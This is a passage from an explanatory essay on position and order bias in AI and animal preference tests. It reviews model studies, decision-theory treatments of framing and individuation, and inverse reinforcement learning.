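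Several improvements in a row can rule out more explanations than a single improvement can. Suppose that, in both orders, GPT-4o takes $4,000 over $3,000 and $5,000 over $4,000. If the position effect has a constant size b, each of these steps must be worth more than b, so the values of $3,000 and $5,000 differ by more than 2b. But GPT-4o will choose by position between the car and a sum of money only if their values differ by less than b, and all such sums lie within a range 2b wide. So if GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders for the car against all three sums, a constant position effect can't be the reason. The same arithmetic rules out a constant threshold like Luce's.

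The car and the money might then be incomparable for GPT-4o, or the position effect might be larger when the choice is between a car and money than when it is between two sums, because options of different kinds are harder to weigh. It would be difficult to tell these explanations apart by increasing the money further, since under both GPT-4o could notice every increase and still choose by position until the sum became large enough.

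## How strongly does position affect preference tests on AI systems?

Position can have almost no effect on a language model's choices, or it can determine them completely, as it did in Claude Opus 4.8's 40 answers of "B". The size of the effect depends on the model, on how similar the options are and on whether the model reasons before it answers. By contrast, when several older models chose from a list of 48 songs, they picked from every part of the list about equally often.

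### Answering at once or reasoning first

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each model answered every question four times, with the correct answer listed first in the first run, second in the second, and so on. The table gives the gap between each model's highest and lowest accuracy across the four runs. With this many questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap much larger than one percentage point.

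| Model | Gap when answering at once | Gap when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap in six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the exceptions, but position affected it less when it used its thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

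Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models have less position bias. When models answer immediately, the evidence for this is weaker, and only the smallest model clearly fits the claim. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. It had a smaller gap than both the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion.

A model with a small gap in one set-up can have a large gap in another. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, even when it reasoned step by step. Adding five answered questions to the prompt as examples, without any reasoning, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points and Qwen3-1.7B's to 56.9. Li and colleagues suggest that such examples can add bias, for instance if some answer letters are correct more often than others.

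We can't apply these figures directly to preference tests, because a model that knows the right answer will usually give it regardless of position. Suppose a model knows the answer to 90% of the questions and picks the first option whenever it doesn't. Its accuracy is 100% when the correct answer is always first and 90% when it is never first. The gap is only ten points, although position determines the model's choice on every question it can't answer. In a preference test between similar options, position may determine most of the choices.

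Many preference tests, including those of Mazeika's team and of Buchanan and Foster, also ask the model to answer without reasoning first, and most of the gaps were larger in that format. Letting a model reason first would probably reduce the position effect, but it could also change which option the model prefers. An experimenter comparing the two formats should therefore look at both the position effect and the choice averaged over both orders.

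### Choosing from a long list

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that people favour early positions in a long list more than most language models do. They used each of 13 models to simulate 1,440 listeners, each with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each listener saw 48 song titles in a new random order, chose four whose lyrics it wanted to read, and then decided which of the four to recommend.

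If position made no difference, each place in the list would get about 2.1% of the selections. Most models came close to this, but two small ones, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, modestly favoured the early places. The human data came from the Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which visitors to a website tried out unfamiliar songs. When the songs were listed in random order, the visitors favoured the early places much more strongly than most models did.

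Hashemi and colleagues think people find it too demanding to explore all 48 titles. Someone who stops after the tenth title can't choose the fortieth, whereas a model receives the whole list before it answers. The tests also differed in that people listened to the songs and could try as many as they liked, while the models read lyrics and always had to choose four.

The models may also have had stronger preferences among the songs. On a measure of inequality that is zero when every song is equally popular, they averaged 0.446 when they couldn't see one another's recommendations, compared with 0.187 for people. Position could therefore still affect a choice between two equally appealing songs, even with an even spread over the list.

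Position may also matter more when it seems to convey information. In another part of the experiment, the prompts included how often earlier listeners had recommended each song. One version listed the songs in random order. The other listed the most recommended songs first and stated that they were ranked this way. For 12 of the 13 models, recommendations moved further from those made without the counts when the list was ranked than when it was random.

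Most of these models probably weren't choosing from the top out of general habit, because they had shown little sign of that habit in the random lists. They may have treated the ranking as advice. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least recommended songs first. Models that habitually choose from the top would then favour unpopular songs, while models that respond to popularity would favour songs at the bottom.

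The 13 models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which have newer successors, and several older ones such as GPT-4o.

### What is the first place worth in money?

If the options have prices, an experimenter can work out how much a model would in effect pay for an option's position. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to book one of two hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. Each model answered "A" or "B" for 240 pairs, then did so again with the rooms in each pair swapped.

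Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, always chose the first room, so its choices can't be used to estimate what it would pay for a view. Reusens and colleagues left it and three other small models out of their main results. The recurring problems were a strong order bias, choices that the rooms' features hardly explained, and an apparent preference for higher prices.

For three larger models, they estimated how much each feature affected the choice and included a constant for position, which plays the same role as the side bias b. Dividing this constant by the effect of price gives the price difference that would cancel out the position effect. For Llama 3.3 70B in the first run, the constant is 1.98 in favour of the first room, and raising a room's price by one standard deviation, about HK$566, lowers the log-odds of choosing it by 1.17. Being first is therefore worth 1.98/1.17 × 566, or about HK$960.

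| Model | Advantage of the first room in log-odds (first run, swapped run) | Equivalent in Hong Kong dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.98, 1.93 | 960, 660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.42, 2.89 | 100, 150 |
| GPT-4o | −0.12, −0.83 | −20, −130 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest position effect in log-odds. By these estimates, it would choose the first of two identical rooms more than 90% of the time. But its choices also depended so heavily on price that a discount of HK$100 to HK$150 on the second room would cancel the first room's advantage. For Llama 3.3 70B, being first was worth more than a harbour view, which was worth about HK$510 in one run and HK$190 in the other. A user who relied on Llama to book a room could therefore get a clearly worse deal because of the order of the listings.

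Reusens and colleagues write that GPT-4o showed little or no systematic order bias. In the first run, its constant did not differ significantly from zero, but in the swapped run it significantly favoured the second room. That effect was worth only about HK$130, whereas any two rooms with different prices were at least HK$400 apart.

Buchanan and Foster found a stronger effect when two portfolios were identical, with GPT-4o choosing one label more than 99% of the time. The two results may be compatible, because the hotel rooms could differ in seven ways and probably few pairs were close to equal in value. A model that goes by position only when options are nearly equal would show little position effect in such a test. The dollar calculation also assumes that position adds the same amount in every pair. If its effect shrinks as the rooms become less alike, the dollar figures are too low for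 similar rooms.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B date from 2024, and Google has announced a successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reusens and colleagues note that Allouah and colleagues (2025) reported similar order effects, and warn that more capable models still show them.

### Choosing between rooms

Position can also mean a location the model visits. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) built a virtual environment with four rooms off a hallway. Each room held 20 letters to the model on one theme. The themes were the model's own interests, coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism that belittled the model. The researchers had first identified each model's interests by asking it 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about.

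Each session began with a tour of the four rooms, during which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and wrote a sentence or two about what each room contained. It could still see these descriptions for the rest of the session, so it didn't have to discover or remember what was where. It then started in the hallway and could enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway, or wait and think. It automatically replied to each letter it read.

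The researchers assigned the themes to the rooms at random in every session and shuffled the letters within each room. A model that always went to Room 1 would therefore find its own interests there in about a quarter of the sessions. When the models could explore freely, Claude Opus 4 went to its interests first in nine of ten sessions and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. A fixed habit of starting in one room would produce nine or more matches in ten only about three times in 100,000. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went to its interests first in four of ten sessions, and chance would produce at least that many matches about 22% of the time.

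Tagliabue and Dung then introduced coins to see how strong these preferences were. After the model had read four letters, it learned that entering a room would cost or earn coins. In the cost condition, it had 200 coins, and entry cost 20 for the room about its own interests, 2 for the criticism room and 10 for each of the others. In the reward condition, it started with no coins and earned 2 for entering the room about its interests, 20 for the criticism room and 10 for each of the others. Each model completed ten sessions in each condition.

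| Letters read per session (own interests, criticism) | Free exploration | Cost condition | Reward condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6, 2.0 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8, 2.3 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

Opus 4 read more letters about its own interests than about any other theme in all three conditions, though their share fell from 43% in free exploration to 36% with costs and 33% with rewards. Sonnet 4 also read mostly about its interests when it could explore freely, but rewards drew it to the criticism room. With costs, it often got stuck repeating the same actions, so its nearly even split across themes may partly reflect confusion.

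The costs were a weak test of how strong the models' preferences were. A model paid only to enter a room and could then read all 20 letters, though Sonnet 4 didn't seem to understand this. The first four letters came before any charge, so a model's choice of first room in the cost condition doesn't show that it was willing to pay. Tagliabue and Dung also acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend coins.

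The rewards have a similar problem, because the models earned coins for entering a room, not for reading its letters. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins per session. At 20 coins a visit, that is more than 50 visits, but it read only about six letters. It was evidently responding to the coins, so we can learn little from its behaviour about how it regarded the criticism.

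Sonnet 3.7's even spread in free exploration is also hard to interpret. When the researchers tried telling it that there were 80 letters in all, it took this as an instruction to read every one. It may have treated the rooms as a job to finish, much as the mice in the T-maze explored both branches. If it tended to go through the rooms in numerical order, random assignment would hide this, since each theme would come first equally often in the long run. Counting visits by room number as well as by theme would reveal it.

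Newer models have now replaced all three. The experiment is good evidence that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 responded to what was in the rooms, but weaker evidence about how much they would give up to get it.

### What remains when order is controlled?

A longer description can raise an option's value in either position. In one version of the hotel test, Reusens and colleagues added two sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view. This almost doubled the amount Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for the view, from an average of about HK$250, and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini's increase was larger than its position effect. Swapping the rooms can't correct for this, because the longer description moves with the room.

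A model's preferences can also depend on what it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries and between other outcomes. They posed the question either on its own or as part of a task to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing, and the researchers presented the countries in both orders.

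Trhlik and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15, on questions ranging from which had "better vibes" to which had a higher life expectancy. The models chose the same country in both orders in about 80% of trials. The other 20% may reflect ordinary randomness as well as position. One of the main tests used only the consistent choices, so position couldn't account for the differences it found. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and question. Of these 300 comparisons, 111 showed a significant difference, while about 15 would be expected by chance.

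In another test, Trhlik and colleagues estimated the models' exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region were worth one life in another. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. A model that valued one outcome as highly as ten of another in one context might value it as highly as four or 25 in the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context in the country test, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove the problem. They also mention an Anthropic system card, a developer's report on testing a model, which found that pairwise preferences changed substantially depending on who was asking and how.

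Even within one context, a model's choices may not fit a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young compared the choices of seven models on four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

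If each item has a fixed value plus the same kind of random noise, choices should follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time, because x and z are further apart in value than either of the other pairs. Chawla and colleagues found that, in nearly all combinations of model and task, the models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time.

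However, looking at one order at a time doesn't rule out a position effect. Suppose a model values x at 2, y at 1 and z at 0, and adds 1.5 to whichever comes first. If z always comes before y, y before x, and z before x, the model chooses z over y, y over x, and x over z. These choices form a cycle even though the model has a single ranking. Averaging over both orders turns the first two pairs into ties, while x still beats z, so the cycle disappears.

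The rule also doesn't hold for every random utility model. In the one Mazeika's team used, each outcome has its own amount of noise. If x has a slightly higher average value than y but is much noisier, the AI may choose y over z more reliably than x over z. This breaks the rule, although x, y and z still have a clear ranking by average value.

If choices averaged over both orders form a circle, that is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because neither unequal noise of this kind nor a position effect that simply adds to an option's value can produce one. In the car dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

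Chawla and colleagues suggest that such choices come from a mixture of several rankings. If a model uses each of these three rankings a third of the time, it will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each in two-thirds of its answers:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Estimates of how many rankings are needed to explain a model's choices vary widely. One was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemma, but its judgements of jokes needed about three, and OLMo 3 7B's judgements of city populations needed nearly five. A city's population is a matter of fact, so these rankings are unlikely to be competing sets of values. Some may only describe patterns in the model's mistakes, and the same could be true in the moral task.

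Asking for a number instead of a choice avoids the need to pick between positions, but the answers can still be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. They also presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

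If a person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and both cost $300, the second would have to become $100 more expensive for the two to be equally attractive. Ford and colleagues found large and persistent disagreements between models' answers about single items and their answers about pairs. Repeating each question reduced the random variation but not the disagreement. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this isn't direct evidence about their own. But position in a pair can't have influenced the answers about single items, because those questions had no second option.

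## When is a liking for a place a preference in its own right?

A mouse chooses between juice and water in a T-maze and always goes left, where the arm happens to be darker. Juice is on the left in half the trials, so the mouse gets juice half the time, and an experimenter studying drinks will record a side bias. But the mouse may feel safer in the dark and so be getting what it wants on every trial. In the NC3Rs' two linked cages, which differ only in lighting, the experimenter would count the same behaviour as a preference for the darker cage.

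Whether the mouse has a bias or a preference therefore depends partly on what we take the options to be. If they are "juice" and "water", the mouse's choice changes whenever the drinks change sides, although the options stay the same. If they are "juice in the dark", "water in the light" and so on, the mouse has consistently chosen the dark. Philosophers call this the problem of individuation, which means deciding when two options count as the same.

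### Cake, apples and garden chairs

People also make choices that look inconsistent until we describe the options more fully. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of someone who, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If there are two slices, she takes the smaller. If the host adds a third slice, larger than both, she takes the one she just turned down. Another of Sen's diners takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one to be polite.

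A menu can also convey information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer chooses chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but chooses steak when it also lists frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he may reasonably think that a kitchen that serves them can cook a good steak.

Sometimes it matters who makes the choice. In a 1997 article, Sen describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but won't rush to take it herself. She ends up in a different chair depending on who chooses, even though the same chairs are available.

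Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices of cake conflict if she cares only about size, but not if she also cares about manners. The mouse's choices likewise conflict if it cares only about drinks.

### How finely should we describe an option?

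Describing the options in enough detail can make any set of choices consistent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if we included every feature of the situation in an option's description, each option would be available in only one situation. We then couldn't use a choice made on Monday with juice on the left to infer anything about a choice made on Tuesday, or with juice on the right. Filipović reports in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that the philosopher John Broome raised the same worry about rules of rationality. If people can always make their choices consistent by redescribing their options, no set of choices can break the rules.

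Ignoring position altogether can be just as harmful. If darkness matters more to the mouse than the difference between the drinks, it will choose each drink equally often in a balanced test. The laboratory may conclude that the mouse has no preference worth acting on, and house it under bright lights.

Broome proposed a middle course in *Weighing Goods* (1991), which is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Darkness would probably qualify for a mouse, but the letter printed next to an answer would not for a person taking a survey.

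Broome used this idea to argue against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Coherence can rule out preferences only if we first dismiss some differences between options as irrelevant. But that means calling some preferences irrational in themselves, which moderate Humeans don't want to do. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that decision theory starts from a description that already captures what matters to the agent, and does not cover whether that description is legitimate.

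This reply may rescue moderate Humeanism, but the experimenter must still find the right description. An animal can't supply one, and the experimenter's own may be wrong. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) note in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that a decision maker needn't perceive an object objectively. The mouse may see two hiding places that happen to contain drinks, where the experimenter sees two drinks.

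Bernheim and Rangel offer a more practical criterion, which is whether the feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if another person picks it for you, so its colour can be part of the option. The left arm is still dark if the experimenter carries the mouse there, but the mouse's habit of turning left then plays no part. The criterion would exclude the garden guest's reluctance, since taking the best chair is rude only if she does it herself. She does care about being rude, so the criterion can exclude features that matter to the chooser. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other researchers may draw the line elsewhere.

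### Choosing from a list

Economists have several ways to analyse choices that depend on position. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, assume that people choose from an ordered list instead of an unordered set. Two options can be listed in two orders, so a person's choices can follow four patterns.

| Choice from "x, y" | Choice from "y, x" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
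| x | x | x ranks above y |
| y | y | y ranks above x |
| x | y | x and y tie, and the first wins |
| y | x | x and y tie, and the last wins |

Someone who takes tea from "tea, coffee" and coffee from "coffee, tea" therefore ranks them equally and settles the tie by taking the first.

This interpretation depends on a condition called partition independence. Suppose a person splits a list into two parts, chooses from each, and then chooses between the two winners. Under partition independence, she must end up with the item she would have chosen from the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant prove that anyone who meets this condition chooses as if she had a ranking, possibly with ties, and took either the first or the last of the top-ranked items in the list. Whether she takes the first or the last is fixed for each group of tied items.

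A test with only two options can't show whether a subject meets the condition, because all four possible patterns of choice meet it. Three options make six ordered pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, and only 20 of them fit a ranking with this kind of tie-breaking. The subject from the earlier example values x, y and z at 2, 1 and 0 and adds 1.5 to whichever comes first. It doesn't fit, because it chooses by position between x and y and between y and z, but always takes x over z.

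Rubinstein and Salant also describe "place-dependent rationality", in which a person ranks combinations of an item and a place. She might rank "tea in first place" above "coffee in second place", and "coffee in first place" above "tea in second place". They suggest this could happen with search results, where a high place signals that a page is popular or relevant.

The subject that adds 1.5 to the first item fits this model, but so does almost any other pattern of choices. With three items offered in pairs, place-dependent rationality allows 62 of the 64 possible patterns. It excludes only the one in which the subject chooses x over y, y over z and z over x regardless of which item comes first, and the same cycle in reverse. So if we always count position as part of the option, we can still detect inconsistency in principle, but we lose nearly all our power to do so.

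### Choosing in a frame

In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) extend the analysis from lists to frames in general. A frame is a feature of how options are presented that changes the choice without changing the options. In the title, A is the set of options and f is the frame. If A contains tea and coffee, f might be "tea listed first" or "coffee is the default".

Only features that are irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options count as frames. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who chooses a husband for a particular woman. The matchmaker may choose a different man for a different woman, but the woman isn't a frame because matching the same man with someone else is a different outcome. We have to decide whether darkness is a frame for the mouse before using the model.

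In this model, x ranks above y only if the person chooses x over y in every frame. The model therefore doesn't rank tea and coffee for someone who takes whichever drink is listed first, but she need not be indifferent. She may be satisficing, taking coffee when it comes first without considering the tea she would like better. Salant and Rubinstein point out that anyone arranging the list for such a person should put the better option first. The order would make no difference to her if she liked the drinks equally.

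A strong enough frame can hide any ranking. In another of their examples, a person multiplies the value of each item by the number of advertisements for it. If she values tea three times as much as coffee, she chooses tea when the two are equally advertised, but coffee when it has four advertisements and tea has one. Across all possible advertising campaigns, she sometimes chooses tea and sometimes coffee, so neither ranks above the other. An experimenter who recorded the number of advertisements with each choice could still work out that she values tea more.

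### Never choosing y when x is available

Bernheim and Rangel try to work out, without guessing at hidden preferences, which option a planner should give someone. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions and whatever else is on offer. Choosing tea over coffee whichever is presented first meets part of this requirement. But if she would choose coffee from a menu of tea, coffee and cocoa, the rule does not count tea as better for her.

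In their example of the rule, a shopper buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The rule doesn't rank strawberry jam against buying nothing, since he has chosen each when the other was available. He may really prefer to go without jam, or he may have found thirty flavours overwhelming.

The rule can't produce a circular ranking. Suppose x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. If we offered the person all three, she couldn't choose y because x is there, couldn't choose z because y is there, and couldn't choose x because z is there. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three comparisons must be wrong.

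This caution means the rule often gives no answer for people whose choices depend on position. Researchers can get an answer more often by excluding choices made under confusing or manipulative conditions. For example, they might exclude a choice if eye tracking showed that the person never looked at the second option. Bernheim and Rangel want researchers to state their reasons for excluding choices, because the choices alone can't show which conditions to trust.

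### People who choose against the frame

In many studies each person chooses only once, so nobody can check directly whether her choice depends on position. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about a group's preferences from such data. For order effects, their method makes four assumptions:

- The order doesn't change which option a person prefers.
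- The order a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose, as when the experimenter assigns it at random.
- A person who would choose the same option in both orders prefers that option.
- If the order affects anyone's choice, it affects everyone's in the same direction, for example by making people choose the first option.

Under these assumptions, anyone who chooses the second option would have chosen it in first place too. As before, let a be the share of people who choose x when it comes first, and c the share who choose x when it comes second. Then c is the share who would choose x in both orders, and 1 − a is the share who would choose y in both. Goldin and Reck call both kinds of people consistent, so:

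share of people who are consistent = c + 1 − a

share of consistent people who prefer x = c/(c + 1 − a)

They illustrate the formulas with a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. If 65% give permission when that is the default and 40% when it isn't, then 40% would always give it, 35% would always refuse, and 25% follow the default. Among the 75% who are consistent, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to share their data.

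### One hundred people and two orders

Suppose 100 people choose between x and y twice, once in each order. Sixty choose x both times, ten choose y both times, and thirty choose whichever comes first.

| Treatment | The 60 and the 10 | The 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from lists, with tie-breaking | The 60 rank x higher and the 10 rank y higher | They rank x and y equally |
| Place-dependent rationality | They prefer the same item in either place | They prefer whichever item is in first place |
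| Choice with frames | The 60 rank x higher and the 10 rank y higher | They have no ranking, but may not be indifferent |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | x is better for the 60 and y for the 10, unless they choose differently from a longer menu | Neither option is better |
| Goldin and Reck's method | The 60 prefer x and the 10 prefer y | Each prefers x or y, but we don't know which |

The treatments mostly agree about the 70 consistent people but disagree about the other 30. The data can't show which treatment is right about those 30, because their choices are the same under every interpretation.

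Of the 100 people, 90 choose x when it comes first and 60 choose it when it comes second, so order-averaging gives 75%. This is the share of people who prefer x only if the 30 whose choice depends on the order divide equally between x and y. Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 60/70, or about 86%, of the consistent people prefer x. If all of the 30 prefer y, 60% of the whole group prefers x, and if they all prefer x, 90% does, so most people prefer x either way. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, however, giving everyone x instead of y would still be worse for the ten people who choose y in both orders.

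The 86% may not apply to the other 30, because people who follow position may have different preferences from those who don't. For example, people may follow position when they have little at stake. If those who like x tend to like it a lot and those who like y only slightly prefer it, a disproportionate number of the 30 may prefer y. Goldin and Reck found a similar relationship in data on company pension plans, where employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer being enrolled.

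They suggest looking for something that changes how easily the frame influences people without changing what they prefer, such as time pressure. Suppose we give the 100 people more time, and 62 now choose x in both orders, 18 choose y in both, and 20 take whichever comes first. If the extra time made nobody less consistent, ten people stopped following position, and eight of them prefer y. If the remaining 20 are similar, about four of them prefer x, so about 66% of the whole group prefers x. That is well below both the 75% from order-averaging and the 86% for the consistent people.

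If each person had chosen only once, we would know the 90% and the 60% but not how many people followed each pattern. We would then depend heavily on the fourth assumption, because without it up to ten people could be choosing whichever option comes last. If ten did, 50 people would always choose x, nobody would always choose y, and 40 would take the first option. We don't know what the 50 people who choose by position prefer, so the share who prefer x could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

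Asking each person twice avoids this problem, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it. The third assumption can also fail if x has some other advantage in both orders, such as a more attractive description, because some of the 60 would then be making the same mistake twice.

Most importantly for the mouse, the first assumption fails if people value the place itself. Theatregoers who always choose the seat nearest the stage know which seat they like. If the 30 people are like them, they care about the place, and asking whether they "really" prefer x or y overlooks that.

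### Does the subject care about the place?

To find out whether the mouse values darkness, the experimenter can move the dark cover to the right arm and leave everything else in place. A mouse looking for darkness should now go right. The experimenter can also turn the whole maze around, as in the test for a lamp's effect, to see whether the mouse was heading for a particular part of the room. If the mouse goes left after both changes, it probably just has a habit of turning left.

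One trial after each change isn't enough. A mouse that values darkness may have learned to reach it by turning left, and may keep turning left for a while after the cover has moved. The experimenter should let the mouse visit both arms in the new arrangement, then keep testing until its choices are stable.

Even if the mouse follows the cover, it may be moving towards the dark by reflex. Bernheim and Rangel's question about who makes the choice suggests a further test. The experimenter can place the mouse in each arm in turn, leave the exit open, and measure how long it stays. A mouse that likes the dark should stay longer in the dark arm, whereas a habit of turning left at the junction would not make it stay longer in either.

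Another approach is to put a worse reward in the place the mouse usually chooses, such as weaker juice in the dark arm. If the mouse still goes there, the sacrifice gives some idea of how strong its tendency is. But a side bias can produce the same sacrifice. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, in effect paid extra for the hotel room listed first, although the user would get the same room wherever it was listed.

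A better test therefore makes the subject work for what it seems to prefer, in a separate choice before it reaches the point where the bias operates. The experimenter could put a lever in the starting box that darkens both arms when the mouse presses it several times. A mouse that values darkness has a reason to press the lever, but a mouse that only tends to turn left doesn't. A second lever that does nothing would show how often the mouse presses levers anyway, and the experimenter would have to swap the levers' positions in case the mouse favours one side of the box. The mouse also needs practice with both levers, since it might otherwise ignore the working lever only because it hasn't learned what that lever does.

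People may choose the first item because they think its place is a sign of quality, much as Luce and Raiffa's customer took frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a good restaurant. The experimenter can test this by convincing them that the order is random. If they stop favouring the first item, they were using position as evidence about the items and did not value the first place for itself. If they continue, they may still be choosing out of habit or picking between items they like equally. Offering to put an item of their choice first for a small fee would help distinguish these explanations from a liking for the place. A diner who takes the first dish on a menu to save reading has no reason to pay for a different order, but a painter might pay to have her work hung first in an exhibition.

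## Can observed choices separate an agent's values from its biases?

If a mouse presses a lever to darken a maze, we conclude that it values darkness. This assumes that mice work for what they value. Without some assumption about how an agent turns its values into behaviour, its choices can't show what it values, however many we observe. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a version of this claim for AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching what they do.

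### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to behave in a way that earns as much reward as possible, according to a reward function that scores how good each state or action is. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes an agent's behaviour and infers which reward function the agent is pursuing. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using this method to copy an expert's skill from using it to learn a person's preferences. Only the second use requires the inferred rewards to match what the person wants.

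The system needs a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. It could assume that the agent always takes the best action, but real agents make mistakes. Researchers therefore often assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the agent takes better actions more often. The chance of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action, and β is how reliably it picks the better one. With two actions and a β of 1:

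log-odds of going left = value of going left − value of going right

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this equation as the first step in inferring rewards from behaviour. In a preference test, the equation is the u and b model without b.

Leaving out b can cause serious errors. Suppose x is always on the left, and a subject with no item preference goes left 90% of the time. The odds of choosing x are 9 to 1, so a system with no position term estimates that x is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than y. If the experimenter then moves x to the right, the system predicts that the subject will choose x 90% of the time, but the subject chooses it 10% of the time. Partial balancing reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With x on the left in three-quarters of the trials, the subject chooses x 70% of the time, and the system still gives it an advantage of 0.85.

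### When the system lists its favourite first

The error can grow if the system also decides where the options go. Suppose a shopping assistant shows the same subject two products in a list, so that the subject favors the first position instead of the left. The assistant orders the products randomly for the first ten choices, and x happens to come first six times. The subject chooses x six times, so the assistant infers a slight preference for x and lists it first from then on. In the next 90 choices, the subject takes x about 81 times. The subject has now chosen x about 87 times out of 100, and the estimated advantage of x has risen from 0.4 to 1.9. The estimate will approach 2.2 as the data accumulate, even though the subject still has no preference between the products.

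The assistant can also get a real preference backwards. Suppose the subject values y one unit more than x, and coming first adds 2.2 to the log-odds. If the assistant lists x first, the subject chooses x 77% of the time. If it lists y first, the subject chooses y 96% of the time. When the position effect is larger than the preference, whichever product is listed first will seem to be the favourite. Listing the products in random order in a small share of cases would reveal the mistake, if the assistant records the order and corrects for it, as search engines do with clicks.

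Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They say a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour earns them much less reward than they could have had. Listing x first for someone who prefers y is a mild example. But they also point out that there is no natural default to compare with, and in a list one of the products has to come first. The system also can't detect the override without knowing the person's reward function, because the same choices would fit someone who wants whichever product comes first.

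### A planner for every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is the agent's reward function, and p is its planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. The agent's policy, π, states what it does in every possible situation. A pair fits the agent if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so that the problem of separating values from biases is kept apart from the difficulty of collecting data.

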